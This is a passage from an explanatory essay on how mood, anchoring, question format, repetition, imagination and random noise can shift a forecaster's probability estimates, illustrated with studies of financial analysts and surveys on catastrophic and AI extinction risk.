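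Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about people misattributing their moods, and that the large surveys didn't measure mood at all. Simonsohn accepts that the theory may still be right. The problem may be that weather hardly changes people's moods. Yarkoni (2015), in *The mysterious inefficacy of weather*, says most studies have failed to detect such an effect. Moods that researchers create deliberately don't always change people's answers much either. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes experiments that successfully put people in good or bad moods, yet barely changed what they reported about their working conditions, health and personality. There were hints of an effect on job satisfaction, a vaguer question, but the researchers ran so many tests that chance could explain them.

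The surveys therefore cast doubt on the effect the remedy was supposed to remove, and they don't test the remedy itself. Asking about one's mood takes almost no effort, so the forecaster might as well do it, without expecting much benefit.

The forecaster should also be careful about what she blames for her mood. In the first experiment, the students' own writing had made them sad, but they discounted the sadness because someone had suggested the room as its cause. If a sound report on laboratory safety frightened the forecaster in March, and she attributes her unease to a wet spring, she will throw away evidence. And if her mood affected her estimate through memory, knowing this won't bring back the reassuring cases she failed to think of, so she would have to look for them.

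### Financial analysts

Students rating their lives have no particular reason to be careful, but financial analysts do, because they are paid to predict companies' profits and find out every few months how accurate they were.

deHaan, Madsen and Piotroski (2017), in *Do Weather-Induced Moods Affect the Processing of Earnings News?*, compared analysts in different American cities who were responding to the same company's announcement under different skies. This is a good design, because the news was the same for everyone. Analysts with unpleasant weather were more pessimistic about future earnings. They were also slower to respond, or didn't respond at all. Elfenbein (2015), in *The Impact of Bad Weather on Analysts*, gives the size of the second effect as a 9 to 18% lower chance of issuing a forecast or recommendation, from 636,000 observations of 5,456 analysts. *Air pollution and analyst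 information production* reports something similar for dirty air, with analysts 14% less likely to revise their forecasts at the highest levels of pollution. Low spirits might therefore stop a forecaster from making a change that the evidence supports, and she would have no shift to be suspicious of.

The most detailed figures on pessimism come from China, where the Shenzhen stock exchange makes companies disclose who visits them and when. Dong, Fisman and colleagues (2019), in *Air Pollution, Affect, and Forecasting Bias*, matched 1,642 analyst visits with the city's air quality that day and with 3,824 earnings forecasts the analysts issued in the next 15 days. They measured optimism by subtracting actual from forecast earnings per share and expressing the difference as a percentage of the share price.

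On average, the forecasts were too high by 2.05% of the share price. A rise of one standard deviation in pollution lowered that figure by 0.17 percentage points, and a change from good air to severe pollution lowered it by more than 1 percentage point. Pollution five, seven or ten days before or after the visit made no difference, so gloomy cities or seasons alone don't explain the result.

Dong and colleagues also found that the effect was much larger for forecasts of the more distant future, which involve more guesswork. It was clearest in forecasts that analysts issued within days of the visit, and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included all forecasts issued up to a month later. It disappeared when analysts from rival firms visited on the same day, perhaps because they compared impressions. Experience and a good record did not clearly protect analysts from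 the effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out some protection.

None of these researchers measured the analysts' moods. Smog can give people headaches and bad weather can disrupt their day, and either might change a forecast without making anyone sad. Dong and colleagues also found that sunshine had no effect on forecasts, which casts some doubt on the American result. Match results offer a cleaner comparison, because a loss doesn't make analysts physically ill and is irrelevant to most companies' profits. Wu (2023), in *Sports Mood Index and sell-side analysts*, found that analysts were more pessimistic and made larger errors when their local teams were doing badly.

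Season has similar problems as a measure of mood. Lo and Wu (2018) found in *The Impact of Seasonal Affective Disorder on Financial Analysts* that analysts' forecasts of quarterly earnings were more pessimistic and less precise in autumn. In UBC News' *The stock market gets SAD in winter too* (2017), Lo calls the evidence circumstantial because the researchers had no medical diagnoses. He puts more weight on the finding that the same analysts tended to be gloomy every autumn, as people prone to winter depression would be. But analysts tend to follow the same companies every year, some of which may have bad news every autumn.

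Sometimes it isn't clear whether a gloomy experience has distorted a person's judgment or taught them something. *Analysts in the eye of the storm see clouds on the horizon* summarises research by Bourveau and Law (2021), who found that analysts who had lived through a deadly hurricane became less optimistic, even about companies the storm hadn't directly affected. They might have been shaken, or learned that disasters are worse than they had imagined.

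Gloom can also make a forecast more accurate. The Chinese analysts were too optimistic on average, so smog brought their forecasts closer to the truth. If the forecaster's usual 5% is too low, a bad month could improve her estimate by luck.

### From analysts to probability forecasts

No well-known study has recorded forecasters' moods during a tournament like the Good Judgment Project's and compared them with their probabilities. The closest is *The Up Side of Being Down*, by Jannati, Khalaf and Nguyen, which studied Estimize, a website where professionals, students and others predict company earnings. It found that users' errors were about 3% smaller when the share of Americans who reported a diagnosis of depression was one standard deviation higher. The improvement came from forecasts that would otherwise have been too optimistic. But the depression figures are for the whole country, not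 the forecasters, and the main analysis covers only 21 quarters, so anything else that changed over those years could be responsible.

The analyst studies apply only roughly to tournaments. Analysts predict amounts of money, while tournament forecasters give probabilities, often on questions where fresh news leaves less room for feelings. Forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100 leave much more room. Since pollution had its largest effect on the most speculative earnings forecasts, mood may well affect forecasts of catastrophes more than forecasts of next month's election.

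Expressing the Chinese results relative to the usual spread of errors helps show how much this could change the forecaster's 5%. The standard deviation of the analysts' errors was 3.49% of the share price, so a fairly smoggy day moved a forecast by 0.17/3.49, or about 0.05 standard deviations, and severe pollution moved it by about 0.29. Nobody knows the corresponding spread for the forecaster's estimates of catastrophe, so the table uses two possible values, in log odds. With a spread of 1, an upward error of one standard deviation would turn 5% into 12.5%.

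| Assumed spread of her errors (log odds) | 5% after a push like a fairly smoggy day's | 5% after a push like severe pollution's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 8.5% |

An ordinary bad day would barely change her forecast. If her estimates are as loose as the second row assumes, a very bad day could account for three-quarters of her shift in log odds, but even that wouldn't bring her forecast to 10%.

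Her mood in January matters too, because the shift depends on the difference between the two months. If she is always gloomy, gloom can't explain why her estimate rose. If she lives in the northern hemisphere, winter blues would have made her more pessimistic in January than in June, which would have pushed her estimate down between the two months. But suppose she was unusually cheerful in January and unusually low in June, and each mood moved her estimate by 0.29 in log odds. In a neutral mood she would have said 6.6% in January, and with the same underlying view she would have said 8.5% in her low mood in June.

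## How anchors and question formats move estimates

An anchor is a number seen before a judgment that pulls the estimate towards it. Like a mood, it can influence a forecaster without her noticing. If she saw in March someone else's figure for the risk of a catastrophe, it might still have been affecting her estimate in June.

### The classic experiment

In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

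Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman later proposed a simple measure of the effect:

$$\text{anchoring index}=\frac{\text{median after high anchor}-\text{median after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor}-\text{low anchor}}$$

The index is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if they adopt it as their answer. For the wheel it is 20/55, or 0.36. Across fifteen questions about quantities such as the height of Mount Everest, Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average of about 0.49.

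Anchoring is one of the most reliable effects in psychology. The Many Labs project repeated well-known experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. It reported in 2014 that its four anchoring questions produced differences of roughly 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, larger than in the original study. The anchors carried some information, since some people were told that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and others that it is lower than 45,500 feet, but that hardly justifies such different answers.

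Anchors also affect probability estimates. In the 1980s, Scott Plous asked some people whether the chance of nuclear war was above or below a very low percentage, and asked others the same question with a very high one. Those who had considered the high percentage then gave higher estimates.

### Why an anchor leaves no reason behind

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust until they reach a plausible answer, and stop too soon. This seems to happen at least when people supply the starting point themselves. For example, many people asked for the freezing point of vodka start with that of water and work down. A forecaster who starts at 20% and works down may stop at 10%, the first figure that doesn't seem too high. If she had started at 1% and worked up, she might have stopped at 4%. She has no argument for 10% over 4%, and she may not remember where she started.

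Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different explanation, in which a person deciding whether the risk is above or below 20% briefly considers whether it could be 20%, and this brings to mind facts consistent with that figure. In one of their experiments, people who had considered a high average price for German cars were quicker to recognise the names of expensive makes. Adam Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not replicate a key result of this theory, so it is less well established than the anchoring effect itself.

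On Strack and Mussweiler's account, the forecaster might well have something to say if asked for her reasons. She could mention engineered viruses or the collapse of an arms treaty, and both might be real grounds for concern. She couldn't report that a number had determined which facts she thought of. (This is why arguing the opposite case is a popular remedy.)

### Experts

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, in 1987. The agents toured a real house and received thick information packets that were identical except for the asking price. Agents given an asking price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, while those given $83,900 valued it at $75,190. That is an anchoring index of 0.41, compared with 0.48 for business students. The samples were small, but a second house gave a similar result. The students tended to admit that the asking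 price had influenced them, while the agents denied it.

In a real sale, the asking price reflects some of what the seller knows, so it's reasonable for an agent to consider it. The agents' mistake was to think they had ignored it.

Sean Campbell and Steven Sharpe looked for anchoring in professional forecasts of monthly economic figures such as employment and retail sales. Suppose forecasters mix their best estimate E with the average A of recent months, giving E a weight of w. The published forecast is then

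$$F=wE+(1-w)A,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E-F=\frac{1-w}{w}\,(F-A)$$

If the recent average is 100,000 new jobs, the best estimate is 200,000 and the weight w on the best estimate is 0.8, forecasters publish 180,000. That is 20,000 too low, and anyone could predict the error by taking a quarter of the gap between the published forecast and the recent average. Campbell and Sharpe found such predictable errors in many of the series they studied. Bond traders seemed to allow for these errors, since prices reacted only to the part of the surprise that the formula didn't predict. Dieter Hess and Sebastian Orbe later argued that the test is biased and can find anchoring in forecasters who are using information that past figures don't contain. The study of estate agents is therefore better evidence that experts are susceptible to anchoring, because the researchers chose the anchor.

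### Numbers met by accident

In all the laboratory studies described so far, the anchor was a possible answer to the question. Some psychologists have made the bolder claim that any number people have just encountered can act as an anchor. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. David Shanks and colleagues looked for such effects on price estimates with larger samples and found none. Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in 1996 that copying out pages of large numbers raised people's estimates of how many students would get cancer, but Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman found that small changes to the procedure made this effect disappear.

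So the forecaster should suspect figures that could have been answers to her question, such as another forecaster's estimate or a percentage in a headline, but she needn't worry about house numbers or bus route numbers.

### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

A striking example from catastrophe forecasting comes from a survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

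The researchers then gave the same group a different form, which began with ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

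The answer on extinction fell by 13.6 in log odds, about 18 times the size of the forecaster's shift from 5% to 10%. Justifying that drop would take evidence with a Bayes factor of nearly 800,000 against extinction, but the respondents had received only a list of examples and a new blank to fill in.

A few confused people can sometimes cause effects like this. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) re-examined experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each way it could happen. A small group who gave extremely low answers caused much of the effect. Such a group can't explain the XPT figures, because they are medians, so at least half of the respondents must have put the risk of extinction at about 1 in 15 million or lower.

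The examples and the answer format changed together, so the survey can't separate their effects. The examples may have acted as anchors, since some were tiny probabilities. The 1-in-X format may also have mattered by itself, because few people answering in percentages would think to write 0.0000067%, which is 1 in 15 million. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested that people associate percentages with events like elections, where the chances are usually between 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" with lotteries. Another proposed a test to separate the two explanations. Some people would see the rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and others would answer in the 1-in-X format after seeing only common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

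Some evidence suggests that the examples matter. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, describes a further survey. When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger points out that these people may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low.

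If respondents only meant "very low", their answers on either form tell us little about the probability they would act on. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. Surveys about the size of small groups raise the same problem. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) disputes the popular claim, based on a YouGov poll, that Americans believe one person in five is transgender, and says that nobody really thinks so.

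The survey gives good reason to distrust both medians, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the lower one as the public's true belief. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, so its chance of dying out in any given 78 years is about 1 in 13,000. Humans are more adaptable than most mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons. Someone who had thought about this would probably not settle on a risk a thousand times lower than that.

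### Whether experts are affected as strongly

The XPT's participants answered in percentages, and their medians for extinction by 2100 were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. An employee of the Institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, thought a different question format would have lowered these estimates less than it lowered the public's, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue agreed, but replied that a weaker effect could still be large, since the public's answer fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. If the experts' answers fell by even a factor of a thousand, 6% would become about 1 in 17,000.

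As of September 2024, Karger said the Institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. The estate agents' results are a reason not to assume that experience protects people from anchors. But the agents were valuing an unfamiliar house, while many of the XPT's experts had been thinking about these risks for years, and someone with a settled answer has less need for a starting point.

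The tournament may also have supplied anchors. Its background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI began at 6% and ended at 3%, close enough to 5% to suggest anchoring. But superforecasters had access to the same material and ended at 0.38%, so the list can't have influenced them much. The experts may have been close to 5% because they knew the same arguments as the people who made the earlier forecasts, or because they were the same sort of people.

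### Asking about very small probabilities

People tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks them about it, and then to overestimate it. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, call this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking the question changes the belief it is meant to measure. They planned to test whether good forecasters can make consistent judgments about tiny probabilities, and whether they can make accurate judgments in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer. They also wanted to try asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison risk, such as that of being struck by lightning.

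Giving someone a related figure before they estimate is almost exactly the procedure that produces anchoring, yet it can help. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous than lightning and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is around 1 in 50,000, so her estimate went from at least 20 times too low to within a factor of 1.4.

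Lightning was a useful comparison because Rodriguez knew something about how the two dangers compare. Nobody has a similar sense of whether human extinction is more or less likely than a particular baby becoming president. Karger acknowledges that one successful guess doesn't show that the method works on average. Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment on this for the Institute, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers about unlikely events.

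Experiments on other kinds of estimates suggest that the format matters only in some cases. Goldstein and Rothschild's *Lay understanding of probability distributions* found that people's intuitions were much more accurate when they built a whole distribution on a screen than when they answered questions about it directly. But in eight of nine tests in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, giving a best estimate before rather than after a lower and upper bound made no significant difference. Methods that work for ordinary quantities may also not work for extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) concede that it is unclear how much superforecasting techniques improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

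### The forecaster's own number and the crowd's

Forecasting websites usually show a forecaster her last forecast, and often the median of everyone else's. Both numbers are possible answers to the question, and she sees them just before she gives a new forecast.

Her own last forecast can hide a shift or make it look smaller. Suppose she forecast 5% in January and would say 20% in June if she didn't look at the earlier figure. If she does look, and settles halfway between the two in log odds, she will enter about 10%. Her opinion has changed twice as much, in log odds, as her recorded forecasts suggest. Staying close to an old forecast isn't always a mistake, since it may summarise a lot of evidence she has since forgotten. But she should decide how much weight to give it, and she can't do that unless she knows what she would have said without seeing it.

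A crowd median can completely hide a change in a forecaster's view. If her own estimate had fallen from 5% in January to 2.5% and the site displayed 10%, she might compromise on 5% and appear not to have changed her mind.

Seeing the crowd's forecast can also shift an estimate. That forecast is often good evidence, and a forecaster who deliberately moves towards it can state her reason. If she absorbs it without noticing, she may later treat her agreement with the crowd as independent confirmation and move further. Everyone else on the site may be doing the same. In a 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, letting people see one another's answers to factual questions made the answers more alike but not more accurate overall.

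### From 5% to 10%

The forecaster is estimating the probability that a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, a question from the XPT. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%. Suppose she saw one of these figures in March and forgot it. The table shows what her 5% estimate would become if the figure moved it a fifth of the way towards itself in log odds, or 48% of the way, which was the anchoring index for the students in Northcraft and Neale's study.

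| Number she saw | 5% after a pull of 20% | 5% after a pull of 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 9% (superforecasters) | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| 20% (experts) | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 17.8% |

The experts' median could account for the whole shift if it affected her as strongly as the asking price affected the students. The superforecasters' median could explain only part of it, because a pull towards 9% can't take her past 9%. These figures are rough, since the students were valuing a house in dollars with the asking price in front of them. Mussweiler found that an anchor could still affect people's answers after a week, but the effect may not have lasted three months, especially if she has forgotten seeing the number.

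If she does find the 20% in her browser history, she shouldn't automatically go back to 5%. The experts' median is evidence about the risk as well as an anchor, and she may decide it justifies a move to 7% or even 10%. If the 20% had come from a rigged wheel, it would justify no move.

She should also check whether she gave both answers in the same format. If she wrote "1 in 20" in January and moved a slider marked in percentages in June, the change in format might have raised her estimate even if no number she had read affected it.

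## How repetition, familiarity and imagination make an event seem likelier

Between January and June, the forecaster probably read dozens of times that an engineered virus or an advanced AI could kill billions of people. That reading may have raised her estimate even if it contained no new argument and no number to anchor on.

Two psychological effects could raise a forecast. People tend to believe a statement more when they have met it before, which is called the illusory truth effect, and they tend to think an event more probable after imagining it. Both are easily confused with the mere exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc reported in 1968: people come to like things merely by seeing them repeatedly. Students guessed that a made-up word had a nicer meaning if they had seen it 25 times than if they had never seen it. This effect doesn't bear directly on forecasts, because liking something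 is different from expecting it. If reading about AI every day made the forecaster fonder of it, she might even worry less.

### Repeated statements

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave students 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and asked how sure they were that each was true or false. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, with some of the statements repeated each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the others didn't change. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements as well as true ones.

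The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in or brings it to mind. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that people are more sensitive to this feeling of ease than to its cause. A claim may therefore feel right because it is coherent, because they have heard it before, or because the print is easy to read. Bernstein (2005) says fluency also affects liking, so the mere exposure effect may have a similar cause.

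Relying on fluency is often sensible. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, point out that fluency and truth frequently go together, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. But if fluency raised a forecaster's estimate to 10%, she would have nothing to cite for the change and would notice only that 10% now felt right.

Knowing a subject gives only limited protection against the effect of repetition. Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), using falsehoods such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Repetition made such statements seem truer even to students who got the corresponding question right on a later test. A statistical model in which people consult their knowledge only when they aren't relying on fluency fitted the answers better than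 one in which knowledge comes first, which suggests that the students didn't always use what they knew.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for small studies, which tended to report inflated effects, people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time. The effect varied with the conditions:

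| Condition | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People first read the statements passively | 0.47 |
| People first did an unrelated task with them | 0.42 |
| People first judged whether they were true | 0.10 |
| The statements were news headlines | 0.17 |
| The test came more than a week later | 0.25 |

The third row suggests an easy precaution, which is to ask, when first reading a claim, whether it is true. But Ye and colleagues note that the protection seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

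The effect itself can last much longer. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite evidence of the effect after a month, and *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* cites an experiment with a delay of months. So claims the forecaster read in March could still seem truer to her in June.

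Suppose her estimates have a standard deviation of 1 or 2 in log odds, as in the calculation for mood. An effect of 0.25 standard deviations would then raise her estimate from 5% to 6.3% or 8.0%. These rough figures are probably too high for someone who reads about catastrophes all the time. Hassan and Barber showed people statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising, but the second encounter raised it most and each later one added less. The forecaster had met most of these claims before January. Many are also only claims that a catastrophe could happen, which she can believe completely while giving the catastrophe a 5% chance.

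### Imagined events

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but it didn't affect their predictions of the team's record. Some students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference.

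Carroll explained this by proposing that an event seems more likely once it becomes easier to imagine. Steven Sherman and colleagues tested this idea in 1985 by asking students to imagine catching a made-up disease. Doing so made students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. By the same logic, trying to picture a catastrophe caused by AI could lower a forecaster's estimate of its probability if she found it difficult, and a vivid film about one could raise it.

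Derek Koehler reviewed many such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and emphasised a different explanation. A person who imagines Carter winning temporarily assumes that he will win and looks at how well the evidence fits, while neglecting the alternatives. On this account, a forecaster who spends an afternoon working out how a pandemic could kill a billion people should expect to become more confident that one will, unless she also spends time on how the world might contain it.

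News coverage can also make an event seem likelier, without any effort by the reader. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated how often some causes kill and underestimated others. The researchers attributed these errors partly to how memorable the deaths are and how disproportionately people are exposed to them.

### Splitting a catastrophe into parts

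Listing the ways an event could happen can also make it seem more likely. In an experiment in Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen American death was from natural causes. Other students estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

Tversky and Koehler concluded that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, which reflects the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of a catastrophe C, as opposed to no catastrophe N, is

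$$P(C)=\frac{s(C)}{s(C)+s(N)}$$

When someone splits C into specific routes $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, their support usually adds up to more than s(C), because each specific description brings to mind things that the general one didn't. Here is how that could happen to the forecaster, with made-up numbers:

| | Support in January | Support in June |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, as a single item | 5 | |
| Engineered pandemic | | 3 |
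| Nuclear war | | 3 |
| AI | | 2.5 |
| Anything else | | 2 |
| No catastrophe | 95 | 95 |
| Judged probability of catastrophe | 5% | 10% |

Her probability has doubled because the total support for a catastrophe rose from 5 to 10.5, although she has learned nothing since January. If she also listed the ways humanity could avoid one, and their support rose from 95 to 200, her probability would return to 5%.

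Support theory implies that at least one of her answers is wrong but doesn't show which. She may have forgotten about nuclear war in January, in which case the list improved her forecast. Or she may have given every item 2% or 3% because those felt like small numbers, when some should have been given 0.2%.

Experts also judge a possibility likelier when its parts are listed separately. Doctors at Stanford read about a patient with abdominal pain, then assigned probabilities to a short list of possible diagnoses. They gave the catch-all category 50% on average. When the list split that category into several diagnoses and a smaller remainder, the probabilities of the parts added up to 69%.

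In his 2005 book on expert political judgment, Philip Tetlock reports similar trouble with scenario exercises, which consultants recommend to open people's minds. After experts imagined in detail how various futures might come about, including the break-up of Canada, the probabilities they gave to futures that couldn't all happen added up to more than 100%. The exercises most affected the "foxes", who draw on many ideas and were generally his better forecasters. They found some merit in too many of the stories, and their forecasts got worse. The "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, found it easier to dismiss stories that didn't fit that idea.

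The Good Judgment Project later trained some volunteers to imagine more possible futures. It also taught them not to predict too much change and to check that their probabilities didn't add up to more than 100%.

### When repetition is evidence

Hearing a claim twice should sometimes make a forecaster more confident. Suppose a report justifies raising her forecast from 5% to 10%. If a second team then finds equally strong evidence in separate data, she should go to about 19%. If a second report only quotes the first, she should stay near 10%, though she might go slightly higher if its writers checked the original work before quoting it.

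People often miss the difference between several sources agreeing and one source being repeated. In a 2019 study, Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil had people read articles about whether Japan's economy would improve. Some readers saw several optimistic articles that each relied on a different source, while others saw several that all relied on the same one. Both groups were about equally confident that the economy would improve.

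Also in 2019, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann measured the error in a numerical task. Four computers each made an independent guess at a hidden figure. Some participants saw all four guesses. Others saw the first computer's guess and three reports, each averaging that guess with one of the others. If the guesses were 100, 40, 50 and 50, which average 60, the second group would see 100, 70, 75 and 75, which average 80 because the first guess is included in every number. This group knew how the reports worked and could have recovered the original guesses, but many gave estimates close to the simple average of what they saw. They did much better when the researchers drew their attention to the original guesses, so most of them could evidently do the arithmetic.

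A forecaster who reads ten articles about the danger of AI may mistake them for ten independent pieces of evidence when all ten cite the same survey of researchers. This mistake is harder to avoid when she has forgotten the articles and remembers only that "a lot of people are saying this", because she can no longer trace them to a common source.

### A talk on extinction from AI

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people outside the laboratory, at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes about why he thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would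 cause extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
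|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience's response to the arguments could explain this, since newcomers had the most to learn. But repetition could also explain it, because early encounters with a claim have the largest effect, and so could imagination, because newcomers were less likely to have pictured such a disaster before. The experts' fall is weak evidence, as only two of the ten changed their answers.

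People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which Kestin and Soares take as a further sign that people were updating their beliefs. But Koehler's review found that merely imagining a possibility also makes people more confident in it.

A before-and-after survey can't separate these explanations because the whole audience got the arguments, the repetition and the vivid picture together. People may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this problem, which anonymous answers only partly solve. A better test would randomly assign people to hear new arguments, hear familiar claims again or attend a talk on something else, then ask for their estimates in private some weeks later.

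The survey also gives weak evidence that years of reading about AI risk don't steadily raise people's estimates. Before the event, people who had read a great deal about it gave estimates similar to those of people who had read little. But newcomers who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may already be unusually worried, which would hide a difference.

The idea that a forecaster's estimates drift upwards over months of reading is an inference, mostly from experiments on trivia, elections and football. Testing it would require records of both what forecasters read and what they predicted. If the drift is real, their estimates should rise most on the subjects they read about most, even in months when the articles contain nothing new.

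## Random variation in forecasts and how to detect it

Noise in a forecast may have no cause that the forecaster can find, unlike a change produced by a low mood, an anchor or a run of similar articles. She can still estimate how much noise her forecasts contain.

### Asking the same person twice

The most direct way to measure noise within one person is to give her the same case twice without telling her. Robert Hodgson did this at the California State Fair wine competition, where judges unknowingly received three samples from one bottle among about thirty wines. He reported in 2008 that only about one judge in ten kept all three samples within the same medal band. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine ratings ranging from bronze to gold.

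Professional estimates vary too. In a 2007 study by Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen, seven experienced software developers estimated how long sixty programming tasks would take. Six of the tasks came up twice during the three-month study, and each developer's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average.

When a person answers the same question twice, the answers may differ partly at random, and not only because the person has thought of something better. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found evidence of this in 2008. They asked people to guess facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, which suggests that the two contained partly separate errors that cancelled out. Averaging helped more when the guesses were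 three weeks apart.

Real forecasts are harder to repeat, because news arrives between the two answers and the forecaster may remember her first number or see it on the screen. But on a question about 2100, a week rarely brings much relevant news. Suppose she answers a set of long-range questions twice, a week apart, without looking at her first answers, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds, about the gap between 7% and 11%. Each difference contains the noise of both answers, so the noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35.

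If the differences follow a bell curve, noise alone would produce a difference at least as large as her 0.75 about one time in seven. With twenty such questions, she should expect two or three to move that far, up or down, even if the evidence stays the same. If she notices one of these changes and looks for its cause, there may not be one.

This method will understate her noise if she remembers her first answers. It also misses any bias that affected both her first and second answers, such as bias from a bad mood that lasted all week.

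### How much of forecasting skill is low noise

Tournament records contain few true repeats, but researchers can estimate noise by comparing many forecasts with outcomes. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and people give the probability of two heads.

Suppose Ann and Ben are forecasting whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. Ann sees the first toss, and says 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Ben sees a toss of an unrelated coin, mistakes it for the first toss, and follows the same rule. Their forecasts have the same average and vary by the same amount, so nobody could tell from a single forecast which of them knew something. Over many rounds it becomes obvious that Ann's forecasts vary with information and Ben's with noise, because two heads come up only when Ann has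 said 50%, while Ben's forecasts are unrelated to the result.

Most people's forecasts contain both information and noise. Someone who sees both Ann's coin and Ben's, and thinks both matter, will forecast 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. Her forecasts have a variance of 0.1875. One third of that variance is information, because it is associated with the outcome, and the rest is noise.

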